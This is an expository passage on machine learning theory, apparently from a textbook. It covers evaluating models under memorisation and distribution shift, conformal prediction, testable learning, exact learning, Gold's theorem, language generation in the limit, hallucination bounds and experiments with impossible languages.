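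It is hard to guarantee that test questions are new to a model trained on much of the internet, since they may be somewhere in its training data. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) shows that if the model may have seen every test example, an evaluator can in general conclude nothing, because a model that has memorised the test answers and is wrong everywhere else produces the same results as a perfect one. Talwar proves that, apart from trivial cases, the only exception is an environment where a small number of inputs make up nearly all of the probability. A large sample then contains most of what users will ask, so a model that has memorised it will serve them well.

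Some real environments come close. Talwar cites an analysis of 4.2 billion words on Reddit in which the 10,000 most common words made up nearly 93% of the text, so a moderately long list of words might be enough to test a program that reads English aloud. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, but they may fall into a small number of clusters.

An evaluator can do better by giving the model new inputs, even without knowing their correct labels. Take the parity functions of section 3, and let x be a test input whose correct label is known. The evaluator adds a random string r to x, bit by bit and modulo 2, and asks the model for the labels of r and x + r. For a parity function, these two labels add up to the label of x. A model that has only memorised the answer for x and guesses the other labels fails this check about half the time, so repeating it with several random strings will usually expose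 the model. Talwar shows that such *self-correctors*, a tool from program testing, make evaluation possible for some natural classes of functions. But they require an exact relation between the labels of different inputs, which doesn't exist for photographs of fish.

### Conformal prediction

A user can also use a held-out set to judge how uncertain to be about a new picture. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

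Suppose the river program has to name the species, and 999 labelled pictures were not used in training. Each of these pictures gets a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct species. Let q be the 900th smallest score. For a new picture, the program lists every species whose score would be at most q.

The guarantee requires the 999 old pictures and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 900 with probability 90%. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, because pictures drawn from a fixed pile without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Exchangeability fails if the old pictures are from summer and the new one is from winter. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the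 network, though a bad network produces longer lists.

The 90% is an average over pictures. If 1% of the pictures show a seabass, a program could always leave the seabass off the list, list the right species for 91% of the other pictures, and still satisfy the guarantee. A separate q for each species prevents this, but it requires a reasonable number of labelled pictures of each.

A useful guarantee of coverage for each individual picture is impossible without further assumptions, for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch theorems of section 2. If no picture occurs twice, a procedure that had to be right 90% of the time for each picture, in any environment, would have to include each species in its list about 90% of the time. Conformal prediction avoids this only because its guarantee is for average coverage across pictures.

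### Testing the assumption along with the learner

A held-out set shows how often a predictor is wrong, but not whether a much better one was available. If a straight line misclassifies 20% of the test pictures, the best line might misclassify 19% or 2%. The agnostic guarantee of section 1 would rule out a much better line, but it requires a learner that provably comes close to the best one.

A *halfspace* is the n-dimensional counterpart of one side of a straight line. Efficient agnostic learners for halfspaces exist if the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Without any assumption about the inputs, every known algorithm takes time exponential in n. The Gaussian assumption cannot be checked directly, because no finite sample can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in the usual strict sense. If the assumption is instead that the inputs are uniformly random strings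 of n bits, checking it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, or about 10^15 for 100 bits.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, found a way to avoid the direct check. In their model, now called *testable learning*, a tester examines the sample before anyone relies on the learner. The pair must meet two conditions:

- For every distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner nevertheless misses its agnostic guarantee.
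- If the distributional assumption is true, the tester probably accepts.

The tester may therefore accept non-Gaussian data, as long as the learner works on them. The second condition rules out a tester that rejects everything.

For halfspaces, the tester compares the sample's *moments*, which are averages of products of coordinates, with those of a standard Gaussian. In the Gaussian, x₁ averages 0, x₁² averages 1, x₁x₂ averages 0 and x₁⁴ averages 3. Suppose a coordinate is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability. It averages 0 and its square averages 1, as in the Gaussian, but its fourth power averages 1 instead of 3, so a tester that checks moments up to the fourth degree rejects the sample.

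Moments are useful here because a halfspace depends on the input only through one weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x. The average of any power of this sum is a combination of moments of the same degree. If all moments up to a certain degree nearly match those of a Gaussian, then w·x has a roughly Gaussian distribution for every w, so it is seldom very large and does not cluster around the threshold. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that each halfspace then has a low-degree polynomial that approximates it well on average. The learner fits the best such polynomial to the labels and predicts using its sign, which brings its error close to that of the best halfspace.

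With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four, and the theorem needs a much higher degree. The combined running time is n to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴, where n is the number of coordinates. Later work reduced the power to roughly 1/ε², which matches the known lower bound for statistical-query algorithms. The running time is polynomial in n for a fixed ε, but even with the improved power, ten coordinates and an ε of 0.1 give 10^100 steps if we ignore the constants.

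For some classes, checking the assumption takes much longer than learning. A Boolean function is *monotone* if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". On n uniformly random bits, an agnostic learner for monotone functions takes time exponential in about √n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time exponential in n. They found a similar gap for convex sets. A theorem that assumes a convenient distribution may therefore apply to the data at hand even when there is no practical way to confirm that it does.

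*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to *property testing*, where an algorithm queries a function to decide whether it has some property or is far from every function that does. The paper's algorithms may abstain, but only if the distributional assumption is false. For the conjunctions of section 1, this protection requires few extra queries, and the total does not grow with n. For monotone functions, it requires many more. If the algorithm has to choose all its queries in advance, about √n are enough when the inputs are known to be uniform. If it must also detect when the inputs are not uniform, it needs a number at least exponential in about the fourth root of n, and the paper's best method uses a number exponential in about √n.

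No one seems to have published a run of such a test on real photographs or text. A test for standard Gaussian inputs would almost certainly reject photographs, because neighbouring pixels are similar and so the average of x₁x₂ is far from 0. A change of coordinates could remove these correlations, but the fourth moments would probably still not match a Gaussian's, since the difference between neighbouring pixels is usually tiny but occasionally very large, at the edge of an object. Rejection would mean only that this theorem gives no guarantee for photographs, and learning might still succeed on them. Testable learning has so far dealt with how to verify convenient assumptions, and researchers would need tests for assumptions that photographs satisfy.

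### Detecting a shift without labels

Distribution shift makes the problem harder, because the labelled examples come from a different environment than the one where the predictor will be used. Suppose a team has labelled pictures from one river and only unlabelled pictures from a second. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires an algorithm that either rejects the data or returns a predictor. Any predictor it returns must have low error on pictures from the second river, whatever their distribution. If the pictures from both rivers have the same distribution, the algorithm must return a predictor with high probability.

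In the simplest case, two measurements follow a standard Gaussian distribution in the first river, and a straight line through the centre separates seabass from other fish. Suppose the labelled pictures determine the direction of this line to within one degree. The lines that are still possible disagree only on pictures in two thin wedges along the estimated line. The wedges cover 4 of the 360 degrees around the centre, so they contain about 1.1% of the pictures from the first river. The algorithm counts how many unlabelled pictures from the second river fall into the wedges. If 1.5% do, the estimated line is wrong on at most about 1.5% of the second river's pictures. If 30% do, the algorithm rejects, even though the line might be right about most of those pictures.

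A line that does not pass through the centre may have almost all the data on one side, and the labelled pictures then barely determine its direction. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to certify that few of the second river's pictures lie on the far side either, so giving the same answer for every picture is accurate enough. The combined method takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)) in d dimensions, far less than moment matching alone. But they prove that for monotone functions and convex sets, any such algorithm needs time exponential in d.

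This guarantee assumes that one line correctly separates seabass from salmon in both rivers. Suppose the fish that look large and bright are seabass in the first river and salmon in the second. The unlabelled pictures from the two rivers could still look the same, so no algorithm could tell from them that the labels differ.

### The term that needs labels

An older bound shows where this limitation enters. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that every predictor h in a class H satisfies

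error in the new environment ≤ error in the old environment + distance + λ.

The distance depends only on the inputs. Any two members of H disagree on some share of inputs in the old environment and some share in the new one. The distance is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single member of H achieves.

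To prove the bound, let h* be the member that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a new input, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree in the new environment. That rate is at most their old rate of disagreement plus the distance, and the old rate is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

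A held-out set from the old environment gives the first term. Unlabelled inputs from both environments are enough to estimate the distance, but Klivans and colleagues note that all known algorithms for doing so take exponential time, even for halfspaces. The estimate is also useless for a network that can fit random labels, because some pair of parameter settings will agree on the entire old sample and disagree on the entire new one. Estimating λ requires labels from the new environment. If the inputs stay the same and every label is reversed, the distance is 0 but λ is 1, because any prediction that is right in one environment is wrong in the other.

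A more recent bound weakens this assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the trained network fixed and search for a "critic", a second predictor that agrees with it on the old inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new ones. They assume that the true labels are no worse for the network than the critic's predictions, which is plausible because the true labels were not chosen to make the network fail. The network's error then rises by at most the amount by which the critic disagrees with it more on the new inputs than on the old ones, plus a correction for finite samples. The bound is only "almost" provable because checking the assumption would require new labels. If the optimiser finds too weak a critic, the bound also looks tighter but may be false (*On the Bayes Inconsistency of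 Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, 2025).

### Accuracy on the line

In practice, researchers have mostly measured what happens under a shift. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues published ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 pictures collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Sampling error of about 1.4 points is too small to explain the drop, and years of tuning to the old test set cannot easily explain it either, because the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The usual explanation is that the two collections differ in some subtle way, despite the careful attempt to draw from the same environment.

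In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers on old and new data and found that their accuracies lay close to a straight line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If this *accuracy on the line* held generally, rankings would stay stable, and the best model on familiar data would also be the best on new data. Labels also seemed unnecessary, because when accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line, and one can measure agreement without labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) confirmed this pattern for data without spurious correlations, but found that agreement and accuracy diverge when such correlations are present.

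A *spurious correlation* is a connection that helps with prediction in the old environment but misleads in the new one, such as a link between daylight and a particular animal in pictures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. When few training labels were wrong, networks with higher accuracy on the old distribution also did better on the new one, but when more labels were wrong, they did worse on the new one.

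Evidence from 2025 is mixed. The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data still appears in aggregate results, for example in *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual changes to images. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but their better performance on familiar images explained the advantage. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that language models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data.

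Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained about 700 to 4,200 models per data set. They searched the aggregated new data for the part where the correlation between old and new accuracy was lowest, then checked the result on models they had not used in the search.

| New data | Examples | Largest part found with a clearly negative correlation |
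|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Wildlife pictures from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new data and −0.60 in the selected part. The correlation stayed positive in random parts of the same size and was almost zero in the pictures that models most often got wrong, so difficulty or bad labels alone do not explain the reversal. The selected parts also had recognisable features. The wildlife pictures included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Among the X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart.

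Salaudeen and colleagues show that a line through averages gives no assurance for a particular group of patients. They searched for the most unfavourable part, so their results do not show that a typical new hospital would see a reversal. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, also from 2025, argues that the line appears because popular benchmarks contain no harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If so, the line is a property of the chosen benchmarks, and using it in a new environment assumes that no harmful shifts occur there, which is what one wanted to check.

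Labelling data from the new environment often takes less work than one might expect given these indirect methods. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 randomly chosen and correctly labelled pictures from the second river are enough to estimate the network's error there to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The team must repeat the test when conditions change, and a rare group of patients needs its own sample.

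### When every answer has to be right

All these methods give an average error under some distribution. György and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal for deductive reasoning, such as applying tax rules or calculating an insurance payment, because a general-purpose system has no fixed distribution of future questions. They propose *exact learning*, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. It requires a correct answer for every well-formed input, which is the same as low error under every possible input distribution.

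The main example from György and colleagues shows that a learner can pass ordinary held-out tests without having learned the correct rule. The input is two m-bit numbers, and the rule is either "the first is at least as large as the second" or "the first is larger". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which for random 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion cases. A learner that picks the wrong rule will therefore pass any ordinary held-out test, but it will be wrong whenever the numbers are equal. György and colleagues prove that, for 32-bit numbers, every learner given fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples fails to identify at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4.

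A learner that always returns "at least as large" would succeed on that rule without any data, which is the trivial solution from section 2. György and colleagues exclude it by considering only learners with certain symmetries. Reversing all the labels of "at least as large" and swapping the two numbers gives "larger". A standard fully connected network treats both labels and all input positions alike, so it has no built-in bias toward either rule and needs a similar number of examples even for one specific rule.

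Carefully chosen examples can avoid this difficulty. One standard method can learn any linear rule on d bits exactly from a suitable set of at most 2d + 2 examples, or at most 130 for two 32-bit numbers. But the teacher has to know the rule to choose them. Training on intermediate steps also helps. In an experiment with simple logic problems, a model trained this way correctly answered 99.9% of problems from an unfamiliar distribution, which is excellent by statistical standards but still not exact.

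György and colleagues support their case with a list of elementary mistakes by language models, some as old as GPT-4. These examples are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but the argument about equal numbers does not depend on them. Verification is a more lasting difficulty. Confirming by testing alone that a network compares 32-bit numbers correctly would require trying all 2^64 pairs. Sometimes a conventional program can check each answer instead, as in formal mathematics, where a mistake by the learned part wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. But if the question is in ordinary language, a learned component usually has to translate it first, and that translation can be wrong.

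But many uses tolerate errors. A fish count that is 2% too low is still useful, and a person can correct an occasional mistake in a draft. For photographs and speech there may not even be an exact rule to learn, and György and colleagues accept that their demand makes no sense there. They also acknowledge that ordinary training might make mistakes rare enough for all practical purposes, but argue that even unlikely errors are unacceptable if the result could be catastrophic, especially as AI systems act more independently.

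The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and confirming a low rate takes many tests. If n random tests show no error, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. To establish a rate below one in a million, a system therefore has to pass about three million tests without an error. A computer can run that many tests quickly if each one only compares two numbers, but the testing is impractical if a lawyer has to check each answer.

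## What do impossibility theorems about language say of trained language models?

Several theorems about language seem to settle what language models can never do, which would save a lot of slow testing of individual answers. The oldest predates today's language models by half a century, and people first used it in arguments about how children learn language.

### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold treats a language as a set of sentences. An opponent picks a language from a class that the learner knows and presents its sentences one by one, in any order and with repetitions allowed, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It gets no feedback and no examples of ungrammatical sentences. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if its guesses are correct from some point on, even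 if it cannot tell when it has reached that point.

Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. For example, the infinite language might consist of "a fish", "a big fish", "a big big fish" and so on. An opponent, who chooses the sentences the learner hears, begins by repeating "a fish". If this continued forever, the language would contain only that sentence, so a successful learner must eventually guess that language. The opponent then adds "a big fish" and alternates between the two sentences until the learner guesses the language that contains only those two. The opponent keeps adding sentences in this way, one per stage. The learner either gets stuck at some stage, and so fails to identify a finite language, or passes every stage, and so hears the whole infinite language but guesses wrong infinitely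 often.

The theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited data and computing time. It applies to the class of languages recognized by finite automata and the class generated by context-free grammars, since both contain every finite language and some infinite ones. A class can be learnable even if it contains infinitely many languages. For example, a learner succeeds on the class of all finite languages by always guessing the set of sentences it has heard so far.

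The same failure also occurs when every language is infinite. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves it for a class of infinite arithmetic progressions, some with a lowest number and others extending in both directions. Whenever the learner guesses that there is a lowest number, the opponent presents a lower one.

### From the theorem to innate grammar

Linguists and psychologists later combined Gold's theorem with the observation that parents rarely correct their children's grammar. They argued that if children learn their language from correct sentences alone, they cannot be choosing from a class as broad as all context-free languages, so something innate must narrow the choice. The best-known proposal for this innate constraint is Noam Chomsky's *universal grammar*. Gold considered this possibility and two others: children may receive corrections that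 researchers fail to recognise, or the order in which they hear sentences may be restricted.

The argument shows that a learner in Gold's setting needs some restriction on the possible languages. But learning in general needs some restriction, as section 2 showed, and the theorem does not establish that this one is specific to language. A limited memory or a general preference for short descriptions would narrow the possibilities too. Parents also don't try to mislead children as a malicious opponent would. And two speakers of English may disagree about some sentences for life, so it isn't clear that children achieve what Gold's learner must.

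If sentences are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a sentence's absence is evidence that it is not in the language. A sentence that makes up 1% of what a child hears has about a 0.004% chance of being absent from the next thousand sentences. In 1969, James Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from such data by weighing each grammar's simplicity against its fit. Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that random sampling does not remove Gold's difficulty if any distribution is possible, because a missing sentence may be too rare to have appeared. But very broad classes can be identified if the distributions come from a suitable computable family.

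Another reply is that a learner may not need to identify anything. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi (2007) applied a theorem by Ray Solomonoff about an ideal predictor, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If text arrives as a sequence of bits from a computable random process with Kolmogorov complexity K, the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most

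(ln 2 / 2) · K,

however long the text is. For a process with a million-bit description, the sum is at most about 350,000, which is negligible when spread over a trillion bits. No computer can run this predictor, so the theorem does not remove the computational obstacles of section 3. But its goal is much closer to that of a language model, which predicts the next token and never has to name a grammar. Gold's theorem therefore does not apply to language models directly.

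### Generating sentences without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's opponent and change only the goal. After each sentence it sees, the learner must produce a new sentence instead of guessing the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces belongs to the language and has not yet appeared. They prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any collection whose members can be arranged in a numbered list. The infinite languages of all possible grammars form such a collection.

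The arithmetic progressions show why this goal is easier. A learner that has seen 10 and 13 cannot tell whether the progression has a lowest number, or whether its step is 1 or 3. But every progression that contains 10 and 13 also contains 16, 19 and 22, so the learner can safely answer with any of these.

In other collections, no new sentence belongs to every language that fits the sample, so the learner has to risk producing a sentence outside the true language. At step t, the general algorithm considers the first t languages on the numbered list and keeps those that fit the sample. A kept language is *critical* if it is contained in every kept language before it. The learner then produces a new sentence from the last critical language.

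Suppose the list begins with the positive whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the true language is the even numbers. After the learner sees 4, 8 and 12, all three languages fit and are critical. The learner uses the multiples of four and answers 16, which is correct because 16 is even, although the learner has the wrong language. When 6 appears, it rules out the multiples of four.

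If a language earlier in the list than the true one lacks some true sentence, the opponent must eventually recite that sentence, which eliminates the language. Once all such languages are eliminated, the true language is always critical. Every critical language later in the list must lie inside the true one, so the learner can safely use any of them without knowing which language is true.

The theorem shows that being unable to identify a grammar need not prevent a machine from producing correct new sentences. It explains much less about why actual language models work. It gives no general limit on how many sentences the learner needs, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such a limit exists for every finite collection. It also assumes that the opponent presents only correct sentences, whereas text from the internet contains errors. Countability matters too, since *On Union-Closedness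 of Language Generation* (2025) shows that when collections can be uncountable, two may each allow generation while their union does not.

### Validity and breadth

The algorithm may become correct by becoming repetitive, drawing its sentences from smaller and smaller parts of the true language as the list of candidates grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Early on, the algorithm has the opposite problem and produces sentences that fit the sample but are not in the language, which they compare with hallucination.

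Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that the trade-off is inherent. They define *exhaustive generation*, which roughly requires the learner to cover the whole language and eventually make no more mistakes, and show that it is impossible for many collections that allow ordinary generation. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) found that, for a large family of generators, full breadth without errors is possible only where identification is possible, so Gold's obstacle to identification also prevents these generators from achieving full breadth without errors.

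A generator can still achieve partial breadth. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei (2025) measured what share of the true language a generator eventually covers, counting along a fixed list of all sentences. They gave an algorithm that covers a positive share for every countable collection of languages, and later proved that the best share one can guarantee is one half. A language model doesn't have to produce every English sentence, so the impossibility of full breadth doesn't by itself limit it in practice. The trade-off matters more when the sentences state facts.

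### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue that no language model can avoid this. They represent the truth as a computable function f that gives the right answer to every input, and count any other answer as a hallucination.

The proof uses diagonalisation. Suppose that h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are all the models in some class that a program can list, such as those that always answer in polynomial time. We can also number the possible inputs and choose f so that its answer to input i differs from the answers of the first i models. The model h₅ is then wrong on input 5 and on every later one. The same holds for every model on the list, so they all hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, however they were trained.

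This proof constructs the function f from the list of models so that f contradicts them. f has no connection to facts such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, so the theorem has the same gap as the Ingenia theorem of section 4. Its definition of hallucination is also very broad, since "I don't know" counts as a hallucination if f gives a different answer.

Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that hallucinations are inevitable in this sense but "statistically negligible" if the training data are good and plentiful enough. Any probability distribution over finite texts places all but a tiny share of its weight on some finite set of them. A model that had learned the right answers for this set would be wrong on infinitely many other inputs, but users would hardly ever enter those. Like the arbitrarily slow rates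 in section 2, this guarantee does not specify how much data is enough, and for open-ended questions the finite set could be astronomically large. The reply shows that the computability theorem cannot explain the errors users actually see, but it gives no reason to expect those errors to disappear soon.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) is closer to practice because it gives an error rate. It considers arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Suppose that each of 100,000 training documents states one person's telephone number, and 20,000 of these facts appear only once. If the documents are in random order, the last one has a 20% chance of stating a fact that appears in none of the others. About 20% of new documents will therefore probably also state a fact that is in none of the training documents.

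A *calibrated* model assigns probabilities that match actual frequencies, so it gives about 20% of its probability to numbers it has never seen. But it has no way to tell the right unfamiliar numbers from the millions of wrong ones. When it generates a document, it will therefore state a false number almost 20% of the time. In general, the hallucination rate is at least about

(share of documents whose fact appears only once) − (the model's miscalibration) − (small corrections).

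The assumptions limit how far this bound transfers. It does not apply to facts that training documents repeat often, or to arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. A model that only repeated its training documents would output no false numbers if the documents were correct, but it would be badly calibrated and lack breadth. Training on next-token prediction tends to produce calibrated models, since miscalibration increases the log loss. But developers usually train a model further before release, and this can teach it to decline to answer.

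In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extend the argument to questions and to errors other than rare facts. A model that generates only valid answers could also sort valid answers from invalid ones by accepting those it gives enough probability. Generation is therefore at least as hard as sorting, and the paper proves that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the sorting error, minus correction terms. According to the paper, a system could still avoid hallucinating by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions, using a calculator for sums and answering "I don't know" to everything else.

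*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to scoring. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of success improves the expected score. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Below that, abstaining scores better, but a model has to estimate p to know when to abstain, and the calculation does not show that training will teach it to do so.

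These limits also apply to a separate program that detects false statements, if it is trained only on correct ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in Gold's setting, such a detector can succeed exactly when identification is possible, which is rarely the case. If the training data also includes false statements labelled as such, detection is possible for every countable collection of languages. This agrees with Gold's finding that negative examples make identification much easier.

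### Possible and impossible languages

The argument from Gold's theorem to innate grammar implies that people can learn some kinds of language and not others. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the programs' success with English would reveal little about how people learn it. No theorem supports the claim of equal facility, and if it is meant to cover all conceivable languages, it conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems of section 2. Whether language models more easily learn the kinds of language that people can learn is an empirical question.

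Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of a collection of English text that approximates what a child might hear. Some versions shuffle each sentence's tokens, either at random or into a fixed order that depends only on the sentence's length. Others reverse all or part of the sentence. In a third group, a marker for singular or plural appears four tokens or four words after the verb, so the model has to count. They trained five models on each version and measured *perplexity* on 10,000 test sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

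English, or the version closest to it, generally had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within short windows. Reversal and counting made much less difference. The models learned to predict the markers in the counting languages, but less reliably than when the marker came directly after the verb. Kallini and colleagues attribute these differences to *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together.

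The random shuffles are poor evidence about a learner's preferences. Ten different tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders, so choosing one at random can add as much as 21.8 bits that no learner could predict. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, make this objection and extend it to the fixed shuffles, which they describe as a separate random language for each sentence length.

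The objection is weaker for fixed shuffles. Each English sentence then corresponds to exactly one shuffled sentence with the same probability, so an ideal predictor would have the same total loss on both. The extra rules are also short, since fixed orders for every length up to 50 tokens take only about 4,600 bits to write down. Slower learning of these languages therefore reflects a bias in the network. But Bowers and Mitchell are right that models learn some impossible languages, such as reversed English, almost as easily as English itself. The results contradict both the claim that language models learn everything equally well and the claim that they share all human limits.

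Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, criticises the counting test. Linguists claim that human languages can have dependencies between distant words, but that these follow the grammatical units of a sentence, called constituents, rather than a count of words. In "She open it with a small old key", a counting rule puts the marker after "small", four words after the verb. A constituent rule might put it after "it", the object of the verb. Kallini and colleagues compared the counting rule only with a rule that puts the marker directly beside the verb, so distance alone could explain the difference in results. Hunter proposes comparing the counting rule with a constituent rule that also separates the marker from the verb. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible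 and impossible natural languages*, accept this as a useful next test.

Studies of other languages have produced conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on matching texts in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled version at every stage of training. In the other, Italian, the version with neighbouring tokens swapped had a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. Perplexity did not separate possible from impossible languages when compared across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled within windows of three tokens.

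Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). This count treats near ties like large differences, and one of the alterations only swaps the first and third tokens, which leaves most of a long sentence intact. Local shuffling was harder than the real language in eight of the nine cases. They also used a different tokeniser and training schedule, and they acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), every model again did better on natural language than on a locally shuffled version. The bias towards locality therefore seems fairly robust, but the evidence on reversal and counting is not.

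Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its unaltered version.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
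| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, the difference for random shuffles grew slightly with size, as expected if better models use more of the order in English. For the other alterations, the largest models had the smallest differences. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, but the Llama and Qwen models had trained on 9 to 18 trillion tokens before they saw any altered text. Someone who reads English can learn to read it backwards even if they could never have acquired backwards English as a first language. The experiment shows that large models adapt easily to systematic distortions, but it doesn't test what they would learn from scratch.

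The evidence about humans is also uncertain. Kallini and Potts point out that raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, and that experiments with adults cannot rule out the influence of languages they already know. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes one of the earliest experiments, which taught an invented language with "impossible" rules to a man named Christopher. Because he was one adult with an exceptional talent for languages, his results do not establish what every child could learn.

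### Can meaning come from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, even if it learns to produce valid sentences. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It copes with small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered the objects these words refer to.

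Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a model cannot, in principle, learn meaning from text alone. Guerzhoy separates this conceptual claim from their prediction that models trained only on text will make mistakes about the world. The prediction is testable, and it has already failed in one case. Bender and Koller argued that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and that probably no model trained only on text could, but GPT-3 could do simple sums soon afterwards.

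*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill et al., 2021) formalizes the argument. Its learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but never sees the values themselves. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions so that two representations are equal exactly when their meanings are. This is possible if every expression has the same value in all contexts, but it can be impossible if values depend on context, as they do for variables in a program. For example, a function may return "true" for every number, or only for numbers up to some unknown limit. After any finite number of checks without a "false", the learner cannot tell which.

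This has the same structure as Gold's proof because the learner must succeed for every possible limit, and some limit always lies beyond its last check. The theorem does not show that ordinary English contains such hidden exceptions often enough to matter, and under its standard a learner that is usually right still fails. However, the theorem's learner can choose its questions, whereas a language model has to infer equivalences from whatever people have written, so real text could be less informative than the theorem assumes.

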